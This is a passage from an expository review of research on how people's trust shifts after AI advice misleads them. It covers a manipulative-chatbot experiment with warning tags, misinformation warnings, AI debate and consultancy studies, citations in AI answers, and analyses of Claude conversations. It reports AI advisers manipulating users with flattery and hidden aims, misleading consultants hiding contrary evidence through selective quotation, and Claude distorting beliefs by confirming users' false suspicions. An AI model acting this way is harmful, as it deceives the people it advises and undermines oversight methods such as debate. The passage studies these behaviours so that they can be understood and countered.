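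Participants first rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and rated their confidence in each answer. Each person then picked, from the topics they had rated lowest, the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about, and sent the chatbot between seven and ten messages. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and had instructions to back off when the person resisted.

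The researchers gave 238 of the participants an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure used in the latest reply. Tags then marked manipulative replies, including earlier ones. Participants could click on a reply to see the suspicious words highlighted and read how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also see a summary of the whole conversation. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without warnings.

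People moved 15.3 points on average towards the conclusion the chatbot was promoting without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78 per cent. The effect did not differ detectably between the eight topics. Confidence in the answers rose by about 11 points in both groups, with no reliable difference between them.

The rise in confidence in both groups is harder to interpret than the difference in belief. People discussed topics on which their ratings had been low, and low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again because some of them were low by chance. Part of the 11-point rise and part of the 3.3-point shift in the warned group could therefore have occurred without any conversation. This doesn't affect the 12-point gap between the groups, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

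After learning that the chatbot was probably manipulating them, warned participants were still more confident in their answers than before they started. If the warning had badly shaken their trust in their own judgement, their confidence would probably have risen less than the other group's. But participants were rating their confidence in a particular answer, and a person can be sure of an answer while thinking poorly of her own judgement, as with the film-goer who trusted an AI over her own memory. Many of the warned participants may also have had little to regret, since the warning came early and their average belief barely changed.

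They did think worse of the chatbot. These ratings, from 1 to 7, come from before the researchers revealed its hidden aim.

| Rating of the chatbot or its advice | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

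The warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their trust in its competence, which fits the content of the warnings. This difference matters for self-doubt because being fooled by a capable adviser gives people less reason to doubt their own judgement.

A warning can even give people grounds to trust themselves more. One of the 12 people who tried an early version of the interface described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The tags gave this person a name for something they had already noticed. In the main experiment too, warned participants more often wrote that the later revelation confirmed a suspicion, while the others more often described it as news. The interface had raised that suspicion in some of the warned participants, so it is hard to know how many would have had it otherwise.

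Learning that the chatbot was manipulative did not make most people confront it. Smith and colleagues sorted the warned group's 1,927 messages by how people responded to the chatbot. About 40 per cent offered no resistance, 28 per cent argued with the substance of what it said, and 24 per cent tried to redirect it, for instance by asking for something more specific. Fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives. Each person sent about eight messages, and roughly the first three came before the warning, so the share of unresisting messages overstates how passive people were once they knew.

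People who sent more messages that didn't resist the chatbot also moved further towards its conclusion (a correlation of 0.28). Not arguing may have made them easier to persuade, or they may already have found the chatbot convincing and so had less reason to argue. Challenging the chatbot's motives was weakly correlated with smaller changes of belief in either direction. None of this shows that arguing protects people, because the researchers didn't tell anyone how to respond.

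After these ratings, the researchers told both groups that they had set the chatbot up to manipulate people and what its hidden aim had been. The 250 people who hadn't been warned first learned of the manipulation at this point. Their rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and their intention to act on some of it fell from 4.24 to 3.63. Warned participants started lower and dropped less on accuracy, but they still finished lower on every rating of the advice. So people who had trusted the chatbot during the conversation kept a better opinion of its advice, even when both groups knew the same facts about it. Some of the advice may have been sensible, so their remaining intention to act on some of it, 3.63 on a seven-point scale, isn't obviously a mistake.

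The researchers had also asked about AI assistants in general at the very beginning, and they repeated those questions after revealing the chatbot's aim.

| Statement about AI assistants in general | Without warnings, before and after | With warnings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
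| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

All of these falls are statistically reliable except the one from 4.60 to 4.54. Doubt therefore spread from one chatbot to AI advice as a whole, even though the second set of questions named products such as ChatGPT and Claude and were explicitly not about any specific assistant. But the spread was weak, since the largest fall is under 0.6 points, while the warnings alone had lowered ratings of this chatbot's ethics by nearly 1.8.

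Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent reduced general trust in AI. They may be right, but every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so there is no comparison group. People who had talked to an honest chatbot and then read about the manipulative one might have lost just as much trust. Learning that somebody can make an AI pursue a hidden aim is a good reason to trust AI assistants a little less, whether or not one was misled. Participants also answered right after they were told about the manipulation, when they could easily guess what answers were expected. Nobody measured whether the lower trust lasted.

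The wish to double-check advice is ambiguous as well, since it can come from doubt about AI assistants or from doubt about oneself.

The researchers did not ask people to rate their beliefs or their confidence again after the debrief, so the experiment can't show what happens to self-trust when people who have been persuaded find out they were misled. The researchers could have started to find out by asking the 250 participants, many of whom had just been persuaded, to rate their confidence again and to say how well they thought they could recognise manipulation. A third group given an honest chatbot would have shown how much of any change came from being misled.

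The warnings were also better than a real user could expect. DISARM had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply, so it did not have to detect the tactics itself. When the researchers had a language model label the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. An interface built on such a detector would miss some manipulation and flag some honest replies. False warnings could make people distrust good advice, but this experiment could not measure that effect because no honest adviser took part.

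### Warnings and repeated exposure to false news

Research on false news tests more directly whether doubt spills over onto true claims. Participants in these experiments usually see headlines with little supporting argument, and they more often learn that falsehoods are common than that one has fooled them. The research is still relevant because discovering that you fell for a bad explanation serves partly as a vivid warning.

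In the autumn of 2022, researchers tested such warnings on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting unreliable news, or news reports about misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

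In the United States, fact-checks lowered the perceived accuracy of false claims by over a third of a point, and most of the other posts lowered it by less. Several kinds of post also made people about a tenth of a point more sceptical of true claims. Fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones, because they reduced belief in the false claims more, but tips and news reports did not improve it. In Poland, one version of the news reports made people worse at telling true from false claims. The effects in Hong Kong were too small to be reliable.

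People's trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions mostly stayed the same, so people can become slower to believe individual claims without losing trust in their usual sources. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, the effects on both true and false claims had gone. This is some evidence that a few warnings won't make people permanently cynical, though reading two posts is a milder experience than being talked into a wrong answer.

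Warnings about faked video can have a similar side effect. Altay and Acerbi (2023) cite work by Ternovski and colleagues in which alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more sceptical of real videos as well as fake ones. But when a warning blames a particular source, people can shift their trust to another. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that most reporting on misinformation explicitly blames social media. In her two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and news in print more.

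Researchers have argued longest over games that train people to recognise misinformation. The games are based on inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation prepares people for real manipulation. In the usual test, described by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination*, participants rate true and fake news items, play a game such as *Bad News* or *Go Viral!*, and rate items again. Most tests also include a control group that plays an unrelated game. Early results were encouraging because players became better at calling fake news fake.

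Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that earlier researchers had counted the false stories people correctly rejected without properly allowing for the true ones they might now be rejecting too, which is the problem d′ deals with. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the earlier data with a method that tracks how many true and false items a person would accept at every possible threshold, from the most trusting to the most suspicious. If training helps, people should accept more true items for any given number of false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no such improvement from the games and concluded that the games might even be counterproductive.

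Four teams then repeated one of the original *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. All four found that players believed false tweets less after the game, but also believed true tweets less, by the same or nearly the same amount.

*A signal detection theory meta-analysis* (2026), co-authored by Sander van der Linden, pools 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. The analysis draws on much more data, which counts strongly in its favour, and covers videos as well as games. However, pooling can hide differences between experiments, so the four replications of one *Bad News* experiment still matter. It is safest to conclude that training of this kind can help people tell reliable from unreliable news, but not to assume that a particular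 game does so until somebody has tested it with enough true items.

Feedback seems to help. In four of the experiments reported in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation*, the researchers added exercises with feedback to *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. Players who did the exercises became better at telling real news from false than those who played without them, and most of the gain came from recognising real news. This matters for what people are told after they meet misleading explanations, because those who hear only about the cases in which an adviser fooled them have good reason to become more suspicious but little chance to learn which of its arguments deserved belief.

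People who simply come across a lot of false news may never be told which stories were false. *Misinformation in action*, which combines repeated surveys with records of what people did online, links exposure to fake news to lower trust in mainstream media across party lines. This link doesn't establish which came first. People who already distrust mainstream media may seek out alternatives, and fake news may also contain direct claims that journalists lie.

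*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two online experiments in which 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. The share of false headlines varied by group, from 17 to 83 per cent. Participants gave 49,158 ratings in total, or about 18 each, so they saw between about three and fifteen false headlines. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less.

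The full title of the article adds that higher rates of false news fuel overconfidence. This appears to be the opposite of what Parrish and colleagues conjectured. After a session with many falsehoods, people overestimated their own judgement and had a lower opinion of the news.

How strongly this counts against the conjecture depends on what overconfidence means here, which is a gap between how well people think they can do something and how well they actually do it. In an earlier survey, for example, Americans overestimated their ability to spot false headlines, relative to other people, by 22 percentiles on average. Such a gap can widen because people's opinion of themselves rises, or because their performance drops without their noticing and their opinion stays the same. Only the first would mean that exposure to falsehoods increases self-trust, though neither looks like second-guessing.

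The proportion of false headlines also changes the difficulty of the task. Someone who calls every headline false will be right 83 per cent of the time in one group and 17 per cent in another, without any ability to tell true from false. A measure of overconfidence based on the percentage of correct ratings would therefore mix up people's judgement with the group they happened to be in. A measure based on discrimination, or how well people tell true headlines from false ones, would not have this problem.

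In the title of their preprint on the same experiments, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) wrote that higher rates of false news fuel "skepticism in news judgment". They changed this to "overconfidence" in the published title. Both can be true, since people can become quicker to dismiss headlines and more confident in their skill at dismissing them. But the change suggests that the evidence for general scepticism is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence.

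Seeing falsehoods is also different from discovering that you believed them. A reader who rejects fifteen absurd headlines may well feel clever, and wrongly accepting one won't change that if nobody corrects her. The reader of the stowaway argument saw at once that she had picked the wrong answer. An experimenter could test whether such a correction removes the overconfidence by giving half of the people in a study like this one the correct answer after every headline, and asking all of them, before and after, how good they think they are at the task.

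## Whether relying on the source text protects people

Someone who has been misled by a bad argument can decide to ignore arguments and believe only what the document says. In the second half of their 2022 conjecture, the New York University researchers expected misled workers to do this. The strategy seems prudent because quotations are harder to fake than arguments, but how well it works depends on whether people read the story itself, read only the lines an adviser picked out, or just notice that an answer comes with references.

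### What a quotation can establish

Checking a quotation shows that the words are in the document, but not that the adviser chose them fairly or that they answer the question. For example, the lines about the bunk and the rations were genuine, but the adviser didn't mention the cat.

How much a genuine line should move the reader depends on how it reached her. Suppose she thinks the two answers equally likely and opens the story at a random page. To invent some numbers, one page in ten hints at a stowaway if there is one, and one in fifty does if there isn't. Now suppose instead that an adviser with orders to argue for the stowaway searches the whole story. A long story has many ambiguous lines, so the adviser finds something presentable 95 per cent of the time if there is a stowaway and 80 per cent of the time if there isn't. After seeing the same line, the reader's probability for the stowaway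 should be

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.02} \approx 0.83 \quad \text{(random page)} \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54 \quad \text{(adviser's search)}$$

The words are genuine in both cases, but she learns almost nothing from them in the second. She would learn more if a rival adviser had searched the same story and found no cat.

### Judges who could not read the story

The judges in the first New York University experiment could look at the passage for 90 seconds, and they did best when given snippets without arguments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues didn't show their judges the passage. The judges saw only what the advisers wrote and the quotations the advisers selected.

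The 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debating team, took turns as advisers and judges. Each speech in a debate could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in story order. A consultant working alone had twice the space, so judges in both set-ups could see the same amount of text per round.

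Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI advisers. The language model GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and the researchers used a model to pick the most persuasive. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements and were not told whether they were right.

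| Who advised the judges | Right answers in debate | Right answers in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, so the judges gained a good deal from advisers who were wrong half the time. But in the sessions with human advisers, judges were wrong more often in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates). They saw more because consultants quoted more per round than debaters did and the sessions lasted longer.

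Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to rely on quotations because nobody trusts his claims, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer still deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. This may be because catching it in a clumsy lie showed them that its answer was wrong. That was a limitation of a 2023 model, and there is no reason to expect the same of later ones.

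Many of the judges recruited by Khan and colleagues did roughly what the 2022 conjecture describes. In a survey partway through the project, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. They may not have been reacting to being misled, since the researchers had told them which quotations to trust.

The same project used language models as judges and found that they were most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. That resembles the advantage of snippets in 2022, but nobody repeated the test with people. The quotations also came from advisers for both sides in the debates, so a judge who ignored the arguments still benefited from an opponent's search for contrary evidence.

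The more persuasive models in the project tended to use more verified quotations, and longer ones, so such quotations are not a sign of honesty either. A speech full of them may only show that the adviser is good at persuading people.

### Why the judges went wrong

Both teams read the sessions in which a judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes. The table shows the percentage of wrong judgements with each cause related to quotations or intuition. A judgement could have several causes, and a dash marks a cause that the team did not list for that set-up.

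| Cause | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of the misleading adviser | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest adviser chose or used evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear point or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
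| A false intuition misled the judge | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | – | – | 5% | 26% |

Michael and colleagues' percentages are based on only about 25 wrong judgements in each set-up, so a difference of a few points means little.

Selective quoting did the most damage in the consultancies. According to Khan and colleagues, misleading consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges who asked for contrary evidence frequently got none, and couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist. A reader who believes only quotations has the same problem, because the quotations don't show what was left out. Careful questioning sometimes worked, and Michael and colleagues print a session in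 which a judge drew out the right evidence.

In a debate, the opponent can quote what the first adviser left out, but this helps only if the judge waits for it and the honest debater finds the right passage. In debates between people, the judge had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the wrong judgements. Two thirds of the errors in debates between AI advisers involved an honest debater who chose poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the question.

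The errors of intuition are harder to connect with the conjecture. Michael and colleagues describe a misleading debater playing to a judge's false intuition, but in 91 per cent of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. These judges barely favoured either answer at the start. Their intuitions were probably expectations about how people behave or how stories go, which the debater could use. A judge who second-guessed those expectations would have done better, so self-doubt of this kind can be useful.

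Intuition accounts for a much smaller share of the errors in the later study, perhaps because the AI advisers were worse at guessing what a person would find natural. The two teams may also have differed in which errors they attributed to intuition, since each devised its own list of causes and labelled its own sessions.

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of trusting only quotations. Suppose the story never says that the engineer is afraid, but he changes the subject whenever somebody mentions the launch. An honest adviser could quote every such scene without finding a line that says "afraid". The text does mention a bunk and some rations for the stowaway, so a reader who wants proof in the text may prefer that explanation. She would then reject a true answer because no quotation states it.

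### Detective stories in which the debaters kept to the facts

An adviser who can't invent evidence can still choose how to present it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how much presentation matters, using four detective stories with known solutions and no serious crimes. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent person, the one readers had suspected most. The researchers instructed both debaters to stick to the facts of the story but let them interpret the evidence as they liked.

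Each debate had six speeches. Both sides first described the case, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The researchers made one plain version for each story, and sixteen in which the AI rewrote one side's accusation and reply in a persuasive style. The four styles relied on length, technical-sounding language, the way the case was first framed, and people's tendency to miss flaws in reasoning. The side accusing the culprit used each style as often as the other side did.

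The 369 judges hadn't read the story. Each read one debate and named a suspect, with a 50-cent bonus if they were right. Judges agreed with the first speaker 66.9 per cent of the time when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 49.7 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. Using a style therefore shifted judges towards the speaker using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half the gap between those figures (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically reliable alone, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that any style worked better than the others.

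In the plain debates, 70.8 per cent of judges agreed with the first speaker. So a persuasive style gave first speakers no visible advantage, and the whole difference appeared when second speakers used one. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this may be due to chance.

Three features of the design probably made the persuasive effect larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the side using the style and none changed the other way. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was replying to the plain version and could not point out flaws in the new one. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so that style changed the content as well as the wording.

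Even so, keeping to the facts helped the judges surprisingly little. Their overall accuracy works out at about 52 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was low because the facts of each story could support a good case against an innocent person, and the researchers had picked the innocent person who looked guiltiest. The styles were not the cause, since judges were about as accurate in the plain debates, and a style that helps the right side as often as the wrong one shouldn't change the average much. Even the judges who felt surest were right less than half the time.

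Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order. But that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the comparison is between different stories, and the first two may have been easier.

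### Judges who cited physical evidence

After choosing a suspect, judges could explain their choice, and Liu and colleagues sorted 242 explanations by the main reason given. Judges who cited physical evidence, such as marks or objects, had chosen the culprit 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This suggests that relying on the text may help, and the researchers propose testing whether directing people's attention to such evidence would do so. However, their appendix gives reasons for caution, which are clearest when the counts are broken down by story. The third row is calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

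| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, giving another reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All four | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Nearly everyone who cited physical evidence was judging one of the two easier stories. If we leave out the two harder ones, their lead over the other judges shrinks from 31 percentage points to 16 (77 per cent against 61). The remaining lead comes entirely from *The Diamond Necklace*, because in the other easy story, about the quarterback, they did somewhat worse than the rest.

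The solution to *The Diamond Necklace* depended on heel marks in a carpet. The innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets, and many of the judges who blamed him wrote that he had the better opportunity to hide the necklace. Judges explained their choice after making it, so those who had picked the culprit would naturally mention the heel marks, whatever had persuaded them. They may therefore have cited the right clue because they had already reached the right answer.

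In a fair test, researchers would ask a random half of the judges to concentrate on physical evidence before choosing. The test would also need stories in which the physical evidence points to the wrong person. The stowaway argument would be convincing in such a story.

Citing physical evidence did not protect judges from the styles either. In debates where one side used a style, 31 of the 45 judges who cited physical evidence (69 per cent) chose that side, compared with 90 of the other 151 (60 per cent). Each style was assigned to both sides equally often, so about half would be expected to choose that side if the style had no effect. The difference between 69 and 60 per cent could easily be chance, so it does not show that attending to evidence makes people more susceptible. But the appendix reports no protective effect from this or any other common kind of reasoning. The closest to an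 exception was pointing out contradictions. Only two of the eight judges who did this chose the side using the style, but eight judges are too few to support a conclusion.

After giving their verdict, 88 of the 297 judges correctly named the side that had used a persuasive style. They had chosen that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges, so spotting the style seemed to help them resist it. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52 per cent right, against 51 per cent for the others). If a debater with a true case can also use a persuasive style, rejecting whoever uses it means rejecting some true cases.

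Some of these 88 may not have noticed any bias while reading, because people who are asked which side was biased are likely to name the one they have just voted against. Almost half of the people who read a plain debate also reported noticing bias.

### Citations in AI answers

Outside experiments, people seldom get quotations that a program has checked. They get links or citation numbers with an AI system's answer, and have to open the source to find out whether it supports the answer.

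In an American experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 people rated answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. People trusted the same answers more, and were more willing to share them, when they included reference links. Some participants saw a mixture of valid links and ones that were broken or made up, and the invalid links raised trust just as much.

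People shown references clicked more and spent longer on the results. Across the AI conditions, however, people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them. This fits the idea that people look more closely at what they doubt, but the researchers could not assign trust at random, so the result doesn't show that trust caused the difference.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did not raise trust more than one did.

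Participants had to move the mouse over a citation to see where it led. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 per cent, although 42 per cent of the participants who saw citations checked at least one. Answers that participants checked got lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues expected this on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Participants might also have checked first and lost trust because of what they found, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

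The evidence on irrelevant citations is less clear. Answers with random citations got lower ratings than answers with relevant ones. That is odd if people checked only a tenth of the citations, and it suggests that chance played some part. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the paper's direct comparison covers only random citations that people had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, and answers with no citations averaged 7.73, a difference too small to rule out chance. So people seem to trust an answer with a random citation they have checked about as much as an answer with no citation.

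People may not look at references much even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems of mid-2025, without mentioning the references. Rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25 per cent for every system. ChatGPT's references were used most, with rates of about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample was very small, and mouse movements don't capture anyone who reads a source's name without hovering or clicking.

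These results cast doubt on the second half of the conjecture. If a misled reader resolves to trust only answers that come with sources, but then behaves like most of these participants, she will trust such answers more and open few of the sources. Her caution will do little to protect her from an adviser that gives bad references, although it will protect her from one that gives none.

The most encouraging result comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant. Each participant saw a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations and clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance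 on wrong ones, which is consistent with people getting better at telling them apart.

These results probably differ from Li and Aral's partly because Theta's wrong answers came with pages that might contradict them. In Li and Aral's experiment, the text of an answer was the same whether its links worked or not, so a broken link didn't mean that the answer was false. Their participants also gave ratings rather than trying to get a question right. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, participants were less likely to follow a wrong answer when its sources contained helpful information.

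Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to follow Theta's wrong answers. But sources, like explanations, made people more confident in their final answer and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Theta's sources were also just what ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search assistant, had returned. A deliberately misleading adviser would choose its sources more carefully, as the human consultants did with their quotations.

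## Conversation records, surveys and individual cases

Kim and colleagues knew which of Theta's answers were wrong, so they could tell when people were right to follow it. Nobody has a list of the wrong answers in ordinary conversations with AI systems. Someone misled by an AI system in everyday life may find out weeks later or never, and nobody will have asked her beforehand how much she trusts her own judgement. Evidence from ordinary use is therefore much rougher than evidence from experiments, but it comes from people who wanted the advice, some of whom acted on it.

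### What people write to Claude when they regret its advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website of the AI company Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as routine technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on how much they could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, using a four-step scale from none to severe. It also summarised groups of similar conversations. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one step. This is a loose test, because it counts a conversation as a match even if a person rates it "moderate" and the model rates it "severe".

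About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts the rate at one in 2,100 for values and one in 6,000 for actions. The researchers also used the model to look for signs that harm had already happened. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief with Claude's help in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720), and to have acted against their own values on its advice in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270).

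Regret appears mainly among these 270 or so cases. Typically, someone had sent a message drafted by Claude to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner, and then regretted it. A summary of about 50 such cases includes the phrases "I should have listened to my own intuition" and "you made me do stupid things".

The remark about intuition is nearly the opposite of what Parrish and colleagues conjectured. Someone who writes it has decided that her first judgement was right and that she was wrong to let Claude overrule it. She now trusts her hunches more and her handling of advice less. By Bayes' rule, the reader of the stowaway argument should conclude the same. People who make the remark about stupid things mostly blame Claude. According to the same summary, some of these conversations ended in crying and self-blame.

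We can't tell from this how people usually divide the blame. Sharma and colleagues do not count how many users blamed themselves and how many blamed Claude, and the phrases are a language model's illustrations of what users said, not exact quotations. Regret was also one of the signs the model was searching for. The researchers include a user's resentment that "I didn't listen to my gut" among the remarks that would reveal a harmful action. Such a search will tend to find people who express regret, and it will miss those who acted on bad advice and felt none.

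Conversation records also miss anyone who stopped using Claude. Sharma and colleagues point out that their figures are probably too low because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. These missing users could also skew the evidence on whom people blame, since someone who decides that Claude gives terrible advice has good reason to leave without a word, while someone who blames herself can go on asking for help. On the other hand, angry users may return just to complain. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone who expressed regret used Claude less afterwards.

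Most of the users who adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. Consistent with this, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief got more approval than average. Conversations in which someone seemed to have acted against their own values got less approval than average. People who haven't discovered that they were misled can't report how the discovery affected them, and they may feel surer than before, as in the experiments with wrong advice.

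Persuasion also worked differently in these conversations than in the experiments. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with something the user already suspected, such as that a colleague was plotting against her. Unlike the reader of the science-fiction story, who gave up a correct first answer, a user whose mistaken suspicion Claude confirmed was wrong from the start. If she found out, she would have reason to doubt her hunches as well as Claude.

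Some users have little trust in their own judgement. One summary includes the remark "I can't think for myself", and about one conversation in 2,500 had signs of severe dependence on Claude. But it is not possible to tell from a single conversation whether bad advice reduced a person's confidence or whether they turned to Claude because they already had little. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow users over several conversations, which could help to distinguish between these explanations.

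Their method also leaves out wrong technical explanations, the most ordinary way of being misled. The first model filtered out purely technical conversations, and a wrong explanation of why a program crashes is unlikely to count as a distortion of someone's values. Programmers receive many of these explanations and often discover the error quickly because the program still crashes.

### Programmers who use AI more and trust it less

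Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys software developers every year. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reports that more than 49,000 people from 177 countries took part in 2025. The survey found that developers' use of AI tools has risen while their trust in the tools' accuracy has fallen.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
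|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% |

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives the 2025 figures for use, trust and distrust. Tech.co's *Survey* gives the earlier figure for trust, and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) gives the earlier figure for distrust. In 2025, only 3 per cent of developers said they highly trusted the output of AI tools. Stack Overflow has also published another pair of figures showing that trust fell from 40 per cent to 29 per cent. The levels differ between the two pairs, but the drop is about the same size.

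The 2025 developer survey for Solidity, a programming language used mainly for contracts on blockchains, found a similar combination of use and distrust. Of the 1,095 developers who answered, 88 per cent used AI tools at least monthly and 45 per cent expressed distrust in the output.

Part of the rise in AI use in Stack Overflow's surveys could come from a change in the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that in earlier years developers answered yes or no to "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2025 Stack Overflow asked how often they used them. Someone who tries a chatbot every couple of months might have answered no to the old question but can tick "monthly or infrequently" in the new one. The Decoder reports that 13.7 per cent of respondents chose that answer. Another 47.1 per cent used AI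 tools daily and 17.7 per cent weekly, so use is clearly common.

It can make sense to rely on a tool one doesn't trust. Suppose a programmer needs half an hour to write a small function, while getting a draft from an AI tool and testing it takes five minutes. If the draft is wrong, she writes the function herself. If half the drafts are right, the job takes her 20 minutes on average, and she saves time as long as more than one draft in six is right. She could truthfully tell Stack Overflow that she distrusts the tool's accuracy and uses it every day. Lee and See describe this gap between trust and reliance. Her reliance makes sense because she can test the code quickly, whereas a patient given an AI diagnosis has no equivalent test.

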